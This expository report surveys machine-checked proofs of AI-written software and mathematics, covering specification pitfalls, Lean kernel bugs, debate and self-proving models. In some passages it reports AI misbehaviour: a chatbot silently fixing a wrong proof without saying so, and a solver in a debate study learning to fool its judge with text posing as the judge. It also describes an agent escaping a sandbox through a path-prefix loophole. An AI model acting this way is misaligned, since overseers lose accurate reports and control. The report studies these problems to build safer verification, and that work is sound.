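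EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly named Coq, checked Claude's no-crash proofs, which cover 239 entry points. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, reports that a proof for a program of 18,000 instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or about 33 lines per instruction.

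The proofs are about compiled programs, the instructions that a processor runs. This matters because a compiler can introduce errors into correct source code. Layers beneath the source code can also be faulty. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the software that a verified program ran on.

A proof attempt can also reveal that the code is wrong. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overrun a block of memory. This is a strong result for proof over random testing, because fuzzers had already tested these libraries, in some cases for years. But it isn't a controlled comparison, since Claude may have noticed some of the bugs just by reading the code closely, which doesn't require attempting a proof.

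Where Claude fixed a bug before proving a theorem, the theorem applies only to the fixed program and gives no assurance to anyone still running the old version. EconoTimes reports that the published material includes the proofs for targets that needed no changes, and specifications for targets that Claude could not prove. Outsiders can rerun the checks on the published proofs, and Anthropic has invited them to.

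The project also included two proofs that went beyond fuzz tests. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. That description could itself have been wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, and the remaining disagreements, about 850, were all known edge cases.

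### The conditions on the guarantee

The no-crash theorem holds only under certain conditions, and a user who relies on it needs all of them:

- **Entry point.** The proof covers what the fuzz test calls. If no fuzz test uses a certain function or setting, there is no guarantee about it.
- **Input size.** The input must be smaller than 64 MB.
- **Single thread.** The program does one thing at a time. Programs that do several things at once can fail because of timing, and these proofs don't address such failures.
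- **Static binary.** All the library code is in one program file. Most systems load shared libraries when a program starts, and a different version of a shared library could behave differently.
- **Processor.** The program is for RISC-V, an open processor design, and the proof uses a mathematical model of it. Faulty hardware can break the guarantee.
- **Modeled Linux.** When the program asks the operating system for something, the proof assumes that Linux responds as the model describes.
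- **Fixed memory.** The program has a set memory budget.

The choice of processor is probably the biggest practical gap. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with dynamic linking and a different standard C library, glibc. The proofs are still good evidence about those versions, because they come from the same source code as the verified ones, and a mistake in how a library reads a file would usually appear in both. But this is an inference that no checker has confirmed.

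Leip's project shows how hard it is to close the gap. It aims to prove properties of x86 programs that use glibc. Before the main program starts, glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as the RISC-V setup does. One routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simpler library and 316 in the version that glibc selects for the test machine. Work began in mid-September 2026, and by October 30 the team had a checked proof covering complete runs of one program.

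That proof also depends on many conditions. It assumes the specific processor of the team's test machine, a kernel that never refuses certain memory requests, and no outside interference. The theorem also lets the program crash during startup, as long as it does nothing forbidden first. Someone reading only a headline could easily miss that exception, which would matter a great deal for some uses, such as a medical device.

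### What proofs cost now

Anthropic says the work on the 123 libraries took a few weeks. The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that rate 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates the improvement, because machine-written proofs can be much longer than necessary, and because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, which is a much stronger result than showing that it doesn't crash. Even so, no one would have paid human provers to do the October project.

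Google DeepMind followed in November with a proof closer to seL4's. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One of these properties, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read old messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that users have to trust.

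| Project | What the proofs establish | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | A kernel does what its specification describes | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 entry points never crash or misuse memory, under the conditions above | 180 million | A few weeks |
| AlphaProof Code | A Signal test program keeps messages secret and authentic, under assumptions about its encryption | 6.5 million | Four weeks |

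The last two times are calendar times, and the computing bill may have been large. The trend is clear anyway.

As proofs get easier to produce, specifications take up more of the effort. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue this in *The proof is in the spec*, a response to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool. Cherny had asked Claude to formalize a piece of software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but note that finding them doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct. Claude had written both the formal model of the software and the statements about it, and a proof about a model applies to the software only if the model is accurate.

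The two large projects got their specifications in different ways. Anthropic and Theorem used specifications that the libraries' developers had already written as tests. Chaudhuri and colleagues needed new ones, so people guided the agent that wrote them and approved the result before the proving began. The team also tested the specifications by putting two old bugs back into the code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that checked proofs then showed that each bug broke one of the security theorems. This is a good test because a specification that still held with a known bug in place would be too weak, but two bugs is a small sample.

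According to EconoTimes, the Signal result covers only a small test program for conversations between two people and leaves out key generation. If an assumption about the encryption turns out to be false, the theorem will still be true, but it will no longer show that anyone's messages are protected.

### Which safety claims are claims about code

Some hazard-relevant claims concern software that an AI system might attack, such as "No input can make this hospital server misuse its memory." AI models can now find and exploit flaws in widely used programs, so how much harm they could do depends directly on whether such claims are true. This claim is purely about code, and a developer could now reasonably be expected to prove the same kind of claim for a small program that handles untrusted files.

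Memory errors are well worth ruling out. The Heartbleed flaw, made public in 2014, let strangers read parts of a web server's memory, sometimes including passwords and secret keys. A proof that covered every memory-safety error, as Anthropic's do, would have caught Heartbleed if the fuzz test reached the faulty code. A proof that covered only crashes would have missed it, because the server usually kept running normally.

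Other flaws involve no memory error. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* sorts most bugs in encryption libraries into three classes: memory errors, wrong results, and side channels, through which a program reveals secrets by, for example, taking longer over some keys than others. A no-crash proof addresses only memory errors, plus whatever the test's assertions cover. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) similarly notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect.

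A sandbox is a restricted environment that is supposed to stop a program, such as an AI agent, from affecting anything outside it. A developer could have a valid proof that a sandbox never crashes, even though the sandbox lets an agent read the company's passwords. Suppose the sandbox allows the agent to open any file whose path begins with "/agent". The agent can then open "/agent-keys/passwords", because that path also begins with "/agent". The no-crash proof still holds because nothing crashes and every memory access is legal.

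The most important claim is that the agent can never read or change anything outside a stated set of files and connections. This is still a claim about code and can be proved, but someone has to write down the permitted set, and the proof has to cover everything that enforces it. Much of that enforcement usually happens in the operating system's kernel. Anthropic's proofs assume how Linux behaves, so they can't show that Linux keeps an agent contained.

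Researchers have also begun to prove properties of that boundary. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a checked proof about Binder, the part of the Linux kernel that Android apps use to communicate with one another. The proof shows that whatever bytes an app sends, the code that decodes them returns either a valid object or an error and never crashes the kernel. The proof is about a translation of the source code into Lean, so users also have to trust the translation and the compiler. It also doesn't show whether the app should have been allowed to send that object.

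Even with a full proof of isolation, safety would still depend on how people set up the sandbox. If an engineer leaves a cloud-storage password in a file the agent is allowed to read, and the agent has a permitted internet connection, the agent can log in and delete the company's data without violating the theorem.

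## Checking a proof written by a more capable system

Claude's proofs about open-source libraries total 180 million lines, too many for a person to read in full. Anyone who relies on proofs of that size must have a program check them and needs to know which faults the program can miss.

The best-documented example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the 17-million-line Lean proof with Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. A day later, the Lean community's joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence in the proof.

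The statement's writers applied four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, who helps maintain Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, had set out on Xena the week before. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Is the proof valid? Someone who receives a proof about software should also test whatever the proof doesn't cover. This gives an acceptance procedure with five steps:

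1. Read the specification and every definition it uses. This catches a valid proof of the wrong statement.
2. Compile the proof in isolation. This catches incomplete code, and code that attacks the computer or disguises what it proves.
3. List the axioms the proof uses. This catches gaps, and assumptions that the prover has added.
4. Recheck the proof with several independent kernels. This catches a mistake in any one of them.
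5. Test the finished program as a whole. This catches faults in the software around and beneath the verified part.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the strictest checks for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. This is a precaution, since in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) a developer of Lean reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

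### Reading the specification

The formal version of the Riemann hypothesis states that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests this statement by removing one condition at a time. Without the condition about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because zeta is 0 at −2. The condition about 1 is there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Zeta has no value at 1, so Mathlib assigns it one, about −0.977. An early draft of the statement lacked this condition and would have been false if the assigned value had happened to be 0, whether or not the real hypothesis was true.

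Buzzard gives a similar example on Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's short Lean version looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it.

A specification that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strong, because it makes the prover's work easier, whereas one that is too strong tends to be noticed when the prover fails. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a specification that was too weak. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number n from 6 upward is the sum of two odd primes, p and q. Instead of p + q = n, Karazoupis required that p + q − n = 0. The two look equivalent, but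 Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 + 3 − 20 is 0, and the "proof" uses 3 and 3 for every n.

All six kernel checks correctly accepted it, because the statement as written is true. Karazoupis then checked the pair with ordinary arithmetic for 999,998 even numbers, and it gave the correct sum only for the number 6. Testing one other number, such as 20, is enough to expose the problem. A reader of a specification should always try a few concrete cases, especially ones the specification ought to rule out.

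A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that its conditions can never be met. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI translator received a deliberately wrong step of algebra: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean will accept any conclusion drawn from that condition. A developer could make the same mistake by proving that a sandbox is secure "for every valid configuration" when no configuration meets the definition of valid. A recipient can guard against this by asking for a witness, which here would be one realistic configuration that meets the definition.

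With software, the formal model must also match the code. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Claude essentially returned the textbook version of Etcd's method, and it passed the automatic checks. Across leading AI systems, such formal models scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the real system.

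AI reviewers are of limited help with this. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that language models had written for Verus. In a third, 89.5 percent of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful.

Sometimes the formal statement is accurate but isn't the paper's main theorem. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main result, but anyone who heard only that the paper "came with Lean code" would probably have assumed that Lean had checked it.

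### Translating ordinary language

Bastounis and colleagues argue that this kind of mismatch can't be eliminated in general. They distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. One is to find any formal proof of a given formal theorem, perhaps using a written proof as a guide. The other is to translate a written text faithfully, including its definitions and reasoning.

An AI system can produce a valid proof of a claim without reporting that the proof it was given is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot corrected the error without mentioning it and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Lean's acceptance therefore did not confirm the original proof.

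They found less obvious differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. For example, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five, so it is weaker.

Bastounis and colleagues' theoretical argument concerns definitions that may refer to nothing. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, and then says something trivial about 1/(n + 1). If the equation has a solution for every n, no such number exists, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the sentence. But for a suitable family of equations, no algorithm can always tell whether the number exists, even if it could find out whether any given program ever stops. The researchers extend the argument to show that faithful translation in general is harder than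 the problems at any given level of a standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems.

Trying translations until Lean accepts one doesn't ensure that the translation is correct. For example, Lean's operation for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so a statement about the smallest number with some property still compiles when no such number exists, but with a meaning its author didn't intend.

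This result applies to a translator that must handle every possible text. Like Rice's theorem, it doesn't prevent anyone from getting a particular case right. A regulator needs one correct specification at a time, and can ask for a plainly worded one or write the formal version directly.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that OpenAI's Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Mathematicians want to learn from the reasoning in the paper, but someone who wants to know whether a sandbox can leak files mostly needs the theorem to be true. A mistake in the developer's written explanation of the proof would not make the files unsafe.

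The argument matters more when a large body of definitions comes from a translation. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements in one of them. Jack McCarthy examined that book's statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

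### Compiling in isolation and listing the axioms

Compiling a Lean proof means running some of the submitter's code, which could in principle delete files or tamper with the checker. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox first. His computer soon ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

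He also looked for signs of cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and he read all of the roughly 100 it found. These lines defined a shortcut for writing proofs.

Successful compilation can mislead if the build left out the important file. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes this problem in its short checklist for people who think they have proved something. Code can also change Lean's notation so that a weak theorem looks like a strong one on screen.

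A tool called comparator deals with both problems. The recipient writes the expected statement in a separate file, without a proof and using only trusted definitions. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data that can't run code. It then checks whether the proved statement matches the expected one exactly, including the definitions. The result is reliable only if the recipient's file is correct and the submitted proof can't escape the sandbox.

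The exported data for the Riemann proof came to about 62 gigabytes. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the file and instructions, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check.

The next step is to run a single command that lists the axioms, the statements that the proof takes for granted. Lean has three standard axioms, and the Riemann proof uses only those. If a proof is unfinished or the prover has added an assumption, the list includes an extra axiom.

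*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows why this step is worth the trouble. Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks next to a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof used a text-handling function whose compiled code gave a different result from its logical definition. By assuming that the compiled code was right, the proof produced a contradiction, from which anything follows. The kernel wasn't at fault, because the assumption was explicit and appeared in the list of axioms. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

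### When the kernel is wrong

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a more serious false proof, a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. Nobody reported the bug behind it until three days later. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

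The disproof had no gaps, but both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language, were wrong to accept it.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how this happened. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions of data types. Nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated flaw, which its maintainer had already fixed. The disproof put something in the unchecked place that the old nanoda would also accept. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's flaw.

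On July 28 another researcher reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, rejected suggestions to ban the kind of code that had reached the bug, because an attacker could write the stored proof files directly.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more sceptical of independent checking. Paulson, who develops Isabelle, a rival to Lean, knows of no case in which a second checker caught a soundness error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. Paulson thinks Lean's kernel contains too much. Isabelle and similar systems derive complicated data types from a few basic rules, so a mistake in the derivation can't produce a false theorem. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends systems with smaller kernels, or Candle, a version of one such system that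 has been proved correct.

Evidence against the first of these points arrived two days later. De Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The researcher had been looking for bugs, and none of these had misled anyone, but they show that a second kernel can catch what the first misses. A second kernel helps most if its developers wrote it independently. A third checker, lean4lean, also had the July bug because that part of it copied the official kernel's approach.

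### Kernels with proofs of their own

In October 2026 Lean began shipping with a kernel called con-leche. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that Claude wrote it and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. Consistent here means that everything con-leche accepts has a counterpart in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so it can't accept a proof of a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. Con-leche also needs about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

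The guarantee depends on two more assumptions. The first is that the official Lean kernel correctly checked the proof about con-leche. This is the kernel that had the July bug, but a remaining bug would matter here only if that proof happened to rely on it. Rechecking the proof with unrelated kernels would reduce the risk further.

The second is that the compiler and other software that con-leche runs on are sound. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler, and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking method. A false proof would now get through only if two separate sets of tools had matching faults.

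The Riemann proof was an early test. Nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a newer version of con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had given no verdict, because they didn't support one type of definition in the proof. A procedure should record that outcome separately from a rejection.

Size may become a problem because the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest libraries proposed. One existing Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura mentions proposals for mathematics libraries of over a billion.

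### Faults outside the proof

A program with a valid proof can still fail in ways the proof doesn't cover. A team of ten AI agents wrote a compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for any file under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude attacked this library over a weekend without being told that parts of it were verified.

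After more than 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory faults in the library's own code. But it had found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on while running, for example to reserve memory. The error affected every version of Lean at the time. Claude also found that a damaged archive could crash the library's archive-opening code, which the agents had never verified.

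The developer could extend the proofs to cover the archive code. The fault in the runtime is harder to deal with, because nearly every proof about a program assumes that something beneath the program works. Testing the finished program is the easiest way to look for violations of that assumption, so a recipient should ask for the program as well as the proof.

### What people still have to read

Compiling a proof, listing its axioms and running the proof-checking kernels are now automatic. People still have to decide what the specification should require, read it and its definitions, and check whether its assumptions hold where the system will run.

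The amount a person has to read depends on how many definitions the statement needs beyond those that experts have already vetted, not on the length of the proof. Five days after the Riemann proof appeared, Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a version with about 76,000 lines instead of 17 million. Artificial Wasteland counts about twenty lines that a person has to read in either version. The figures below assume, rather arbitrarily, a careful reader who covers one line per minute, eight hours a day.

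| Statement | Lines to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis | About 20 | 20 minutes |
| The classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 | 12 days |
| The Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 | At least 21 days |
| Security of the Signal test program | About 26,000 | 54 days |

The risk of missing a mistake also grows with length. Suppose a reader has a 1 percent chance of overlooking a serious mistake in any 100 lines. The chance of overlooking at least one is then about 0.2 percent for 20 lines, 43 percent for 5,600 lines and 93 percent for 26,000 lines. The real rate is unknown, but one bad definition can make a theorem worthless.

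In October 2026, the AI company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because the theorem says that the list is complete, so a definition that accidentally lost a group would have made it false. Safety specifications mostly lack this protection. If a developer forgets to include one type of network connection, it becomes easier to prove that an agent can't reach the network.

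Shared definitions are probably the best way to keep the reading manageable. The Riemann statement is short because Mathlib already defines the zeta function, and experts have reviewed that definition. A regulator could support a similar library for terms such as "file", "payment" and "network connection", so each new certificate would add only a few lines to read. Certificates would have to name the library version they use. The two Riemann releases contain the same text but rely on different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland found that some of the underlying definitions differ. Nobody had formally checked whether the two statements are equivalent.

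## Interactive proofs and debate

Every certificate so far has been a fixed text that the prover writes and the checker reads. Some are very large, such as the 62-gigabyte file for the Riemann proof. A checker that can question the prover may need to read much less. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* compares a fixed proof to a book, whose reader cannot ask about an unclear step.

The checker chooses its questions at random because they help only if the prover can't predict them. A prover that knew every question in advance could write out its answers, and the conversation would be just another fixed text.

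*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) defines an interactive proof using two error rates, the completeness error c and the soundness error s:

- If the claim is true, the honest prover gets the checker to accept with probability at least 1 − c.
- If the claim is false, no prover can get the checker to accept with probability greater than s.

The checker must work quickly, but the prover can have unlimited computing power.

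### Proving that two networks differ

The standard example uses networks of points joined by lines. Two networks are *isomorphic* if relabeling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose A is a ring of six points and B is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbors, but no relabeling turns A into B. This is easy to see with six points, but with 100 points there are about 10¹⁵⁸ relabelings, and the difference can be very hard to spot.

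A prover that can tell the networks apart can convince a checker that can't:

1. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose A or B.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen network at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which network the shuffled copy came from.
4. The checker rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

If the networks are not isomorphic, the copy matches only one of them, so the honest prover is always right and c is 0. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess and passes each round with probability ½. The chance of passing 20 rounds is 1 in 1,048,576.

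The proof shows that no relabeling of A gives B, which is a negative claim, like most safety claims. It did not require finding a counterpart to the odd ring that settled the coloring problem.

The checker must keep its coin flips secret from the prover. *State of the Art Report* (2023) calls this a private-coin proof, as opposed to a public-coin proof, in which the prover sees the checker's random choices. Someone who reads a record of the 20 rounds can't tell whether the checker leaked the coin flips, so the record convinces only people who trust the checker. A regulator would have to question the prover directly, or use a public-coin proof with random numbers from a source that everyone trusts.

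### What a weak checker can confirm

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs that a fast checker can verify. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. A weak checker can therefore confirm answers it could never work out itself, such as who wins a long board game under perfect play, without trusting the prover.

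The theorem applies to some safety claims. Franco and Gershenson showed that deciding whether an agent with limited memory and running time is safe is a PSPACE problem, so every true claim of this kind has an interactive proof. But the honest prover may need an infeasible amount of computation to answer the verifier's questions. Some smaller problems are manageable. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker, which works out whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state and certifies its answers interactively.

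The theorem applies only to claims about a fully defined computation. Shamir's protocol rewrites the computation as a polynomial, and the verifier asks the prover about its values at random points. A false answer commits the prover to a different polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a random question almost always exposes the false answer.

Human judgment has no formula to rewrite. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat it as a *black box* that answers questions without revealing how it works. They note that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult a black box. Shamir's theorem therefore doesn't help prove a claim that depends on whether people would call an email harmful.

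### Adding an opponent

Debate is an attempt to get around this by adding a second AI system. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two systems argue in front of a human judge and training them by rewarding the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

Counting primes illustrates the idea. Suppose a prover claims there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge asks it to split the total between the two halves of the range, and it says 95 up to 500 and 75 above. The true count for the upper half is 73, so the critic picks that half. The prover then has to split its count for that half, and the range in dispute keeps shrinking. After about ten steps, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

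With perfect play, such debates can settle any PSPACE problem. The method still works if the judge is a black box, because the critic only has to lead the judge to the faulty step. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment, now mainly of historical interest, in which a weak image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels. When two debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time.

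Debate is mainly a training method. After training, the system can answer questions without debating them, so a user receives no certificate with the answer.

### Making honest debate affordable

In the 2018 version of debate, the honest side might need exponentially more computation than anyone has. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, removes this problem for arguments that people could in principle check in full. The prover writes out the whole argument, the critic names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side does little more work than the task requires. If human judgments are consistent, the number needed does not grow with the length of the argument.

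People often disagree, so in another version the prover gives probabilities. Suppose the prover is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates a 75 percent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the critic objects, human raters examine the study. The critic wins if the share of raters who find a clear flaw is far enough from 75 percent.

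This version assumes that small changes in people's answers can't add up to a large change in the conclusion. A number K measures this sensitivity. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million human judgments of the disputed step. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for small constants, but a practical system would need to use far fewer judgments.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that people's mistakes are random. If most raters share a false belief, the protocol will confirm it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such shared errors as an open problem. They verified their theorem about noisy judgments in Lean, but Lean can't check whether real people meet the theorem's assumptions.

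### Flaws that neither side can find

A dishonest prover can also win by splitting a false claim into statements so that the critic can't tell which one is false. For example, fast tests show that RSA-2048 isn't prime, although nobody has published its factors. Suppose a prover claims that it is prime, divides the candidates for its smaller factor into ten ranges, and states for each range that it contains no factor. One of these ten statements is false, but the critic can't tell which without factoring the number, so it has to guess and will probably pick a true statement and lose.

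This is an *obfuscated argument*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which such arguments arose naturally. To prevent them, it replaces the critic with an *estimator*, which only has to give a probability for each statement. The prover must then pick a statement and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

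For RSA-2048, the estimator can give each range a 10 percent chance of containing the factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't reliably pick a range where 10 percent is badly wrong. If it divides a range into ten again, the estimate for each part falls to about 1 percent. The prover's reward depends on the size of the errors it finds, so it gets almost none and no longer benefits from a flaw that nobody can locate.

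The drawback of this protection is that honest provers can count on winning only with *stable* arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each supporting statement is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

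Claims that a model can't do something are often less stable, because they fail if a single route to the harm is open. Suppose a prover wants to show that about 1,000 routes are all closed. It can split the list in half ten times, with ρ = 2 at each split. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. The actual reward could be higher, but the guaranteed minimum here is 1/2,048, which trainers would struggle to distinguish from zero.

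The guarantee against dishonest provers is also weaker than in an ordinary interactive proof, because it holds only on average over a range of questions. A system could satisfy it and still lie undetected about one particular weapon. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

### Models that prove their answers

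Self-proving models keep the stronger guarantee by replacing the human judge with an ordinary program. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 42 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair of numbers −2 and 3, because 42 × (−2) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 42 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can exceed 6. The checker only has to confirm that the sum is correct and that 6 divides both numbers.

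Without proofs, the model was right 99.8 percent of the time. After training on examples of valid proofs, it was right 98.8 percent of the time but could prove only 60.3 percent of its answers. Further training with rewards from the checker raised the share it could prove to 78.3 percent, and training on proofs that showed their intermediate steps raised it to 96 percent. The checker never accepts a wrong answer, so failed proofs reduce only the number of usable answers.

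The method needs a separately trained model for each task, and someone has to write a checker for the task first. Writing a checker is easy for common divisors, but nobody knows what a checker for biological uplift (how much having the model increases a person's chance of causing harm) should check.

### Debate with real judges

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and helped less when the judge could see it too. Three studies from 2026 clarify when debate works.

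*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports decisions from 507 non-experts on topics that included safety concerns about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate, but it didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one side.

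The human judges did improve, but their final accuracy was only about 8 points above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The best human result, 65.3 percent, came from combining several people's answers by weighted voting. The effect on AI judges was less consistent. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

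Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training method at Google DeepMind. One model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. With no critic, the solver learned to trick the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text written to look as if it came from the judge or a critic.

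Adding a critic largely stopped this. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7 percent with a critic, compared with 72.6 percent without one and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, whereas without one it declined as training went on. This stability would be valuable for tasks whose answers nobody can check, because trainers wouldn't know when to stop.

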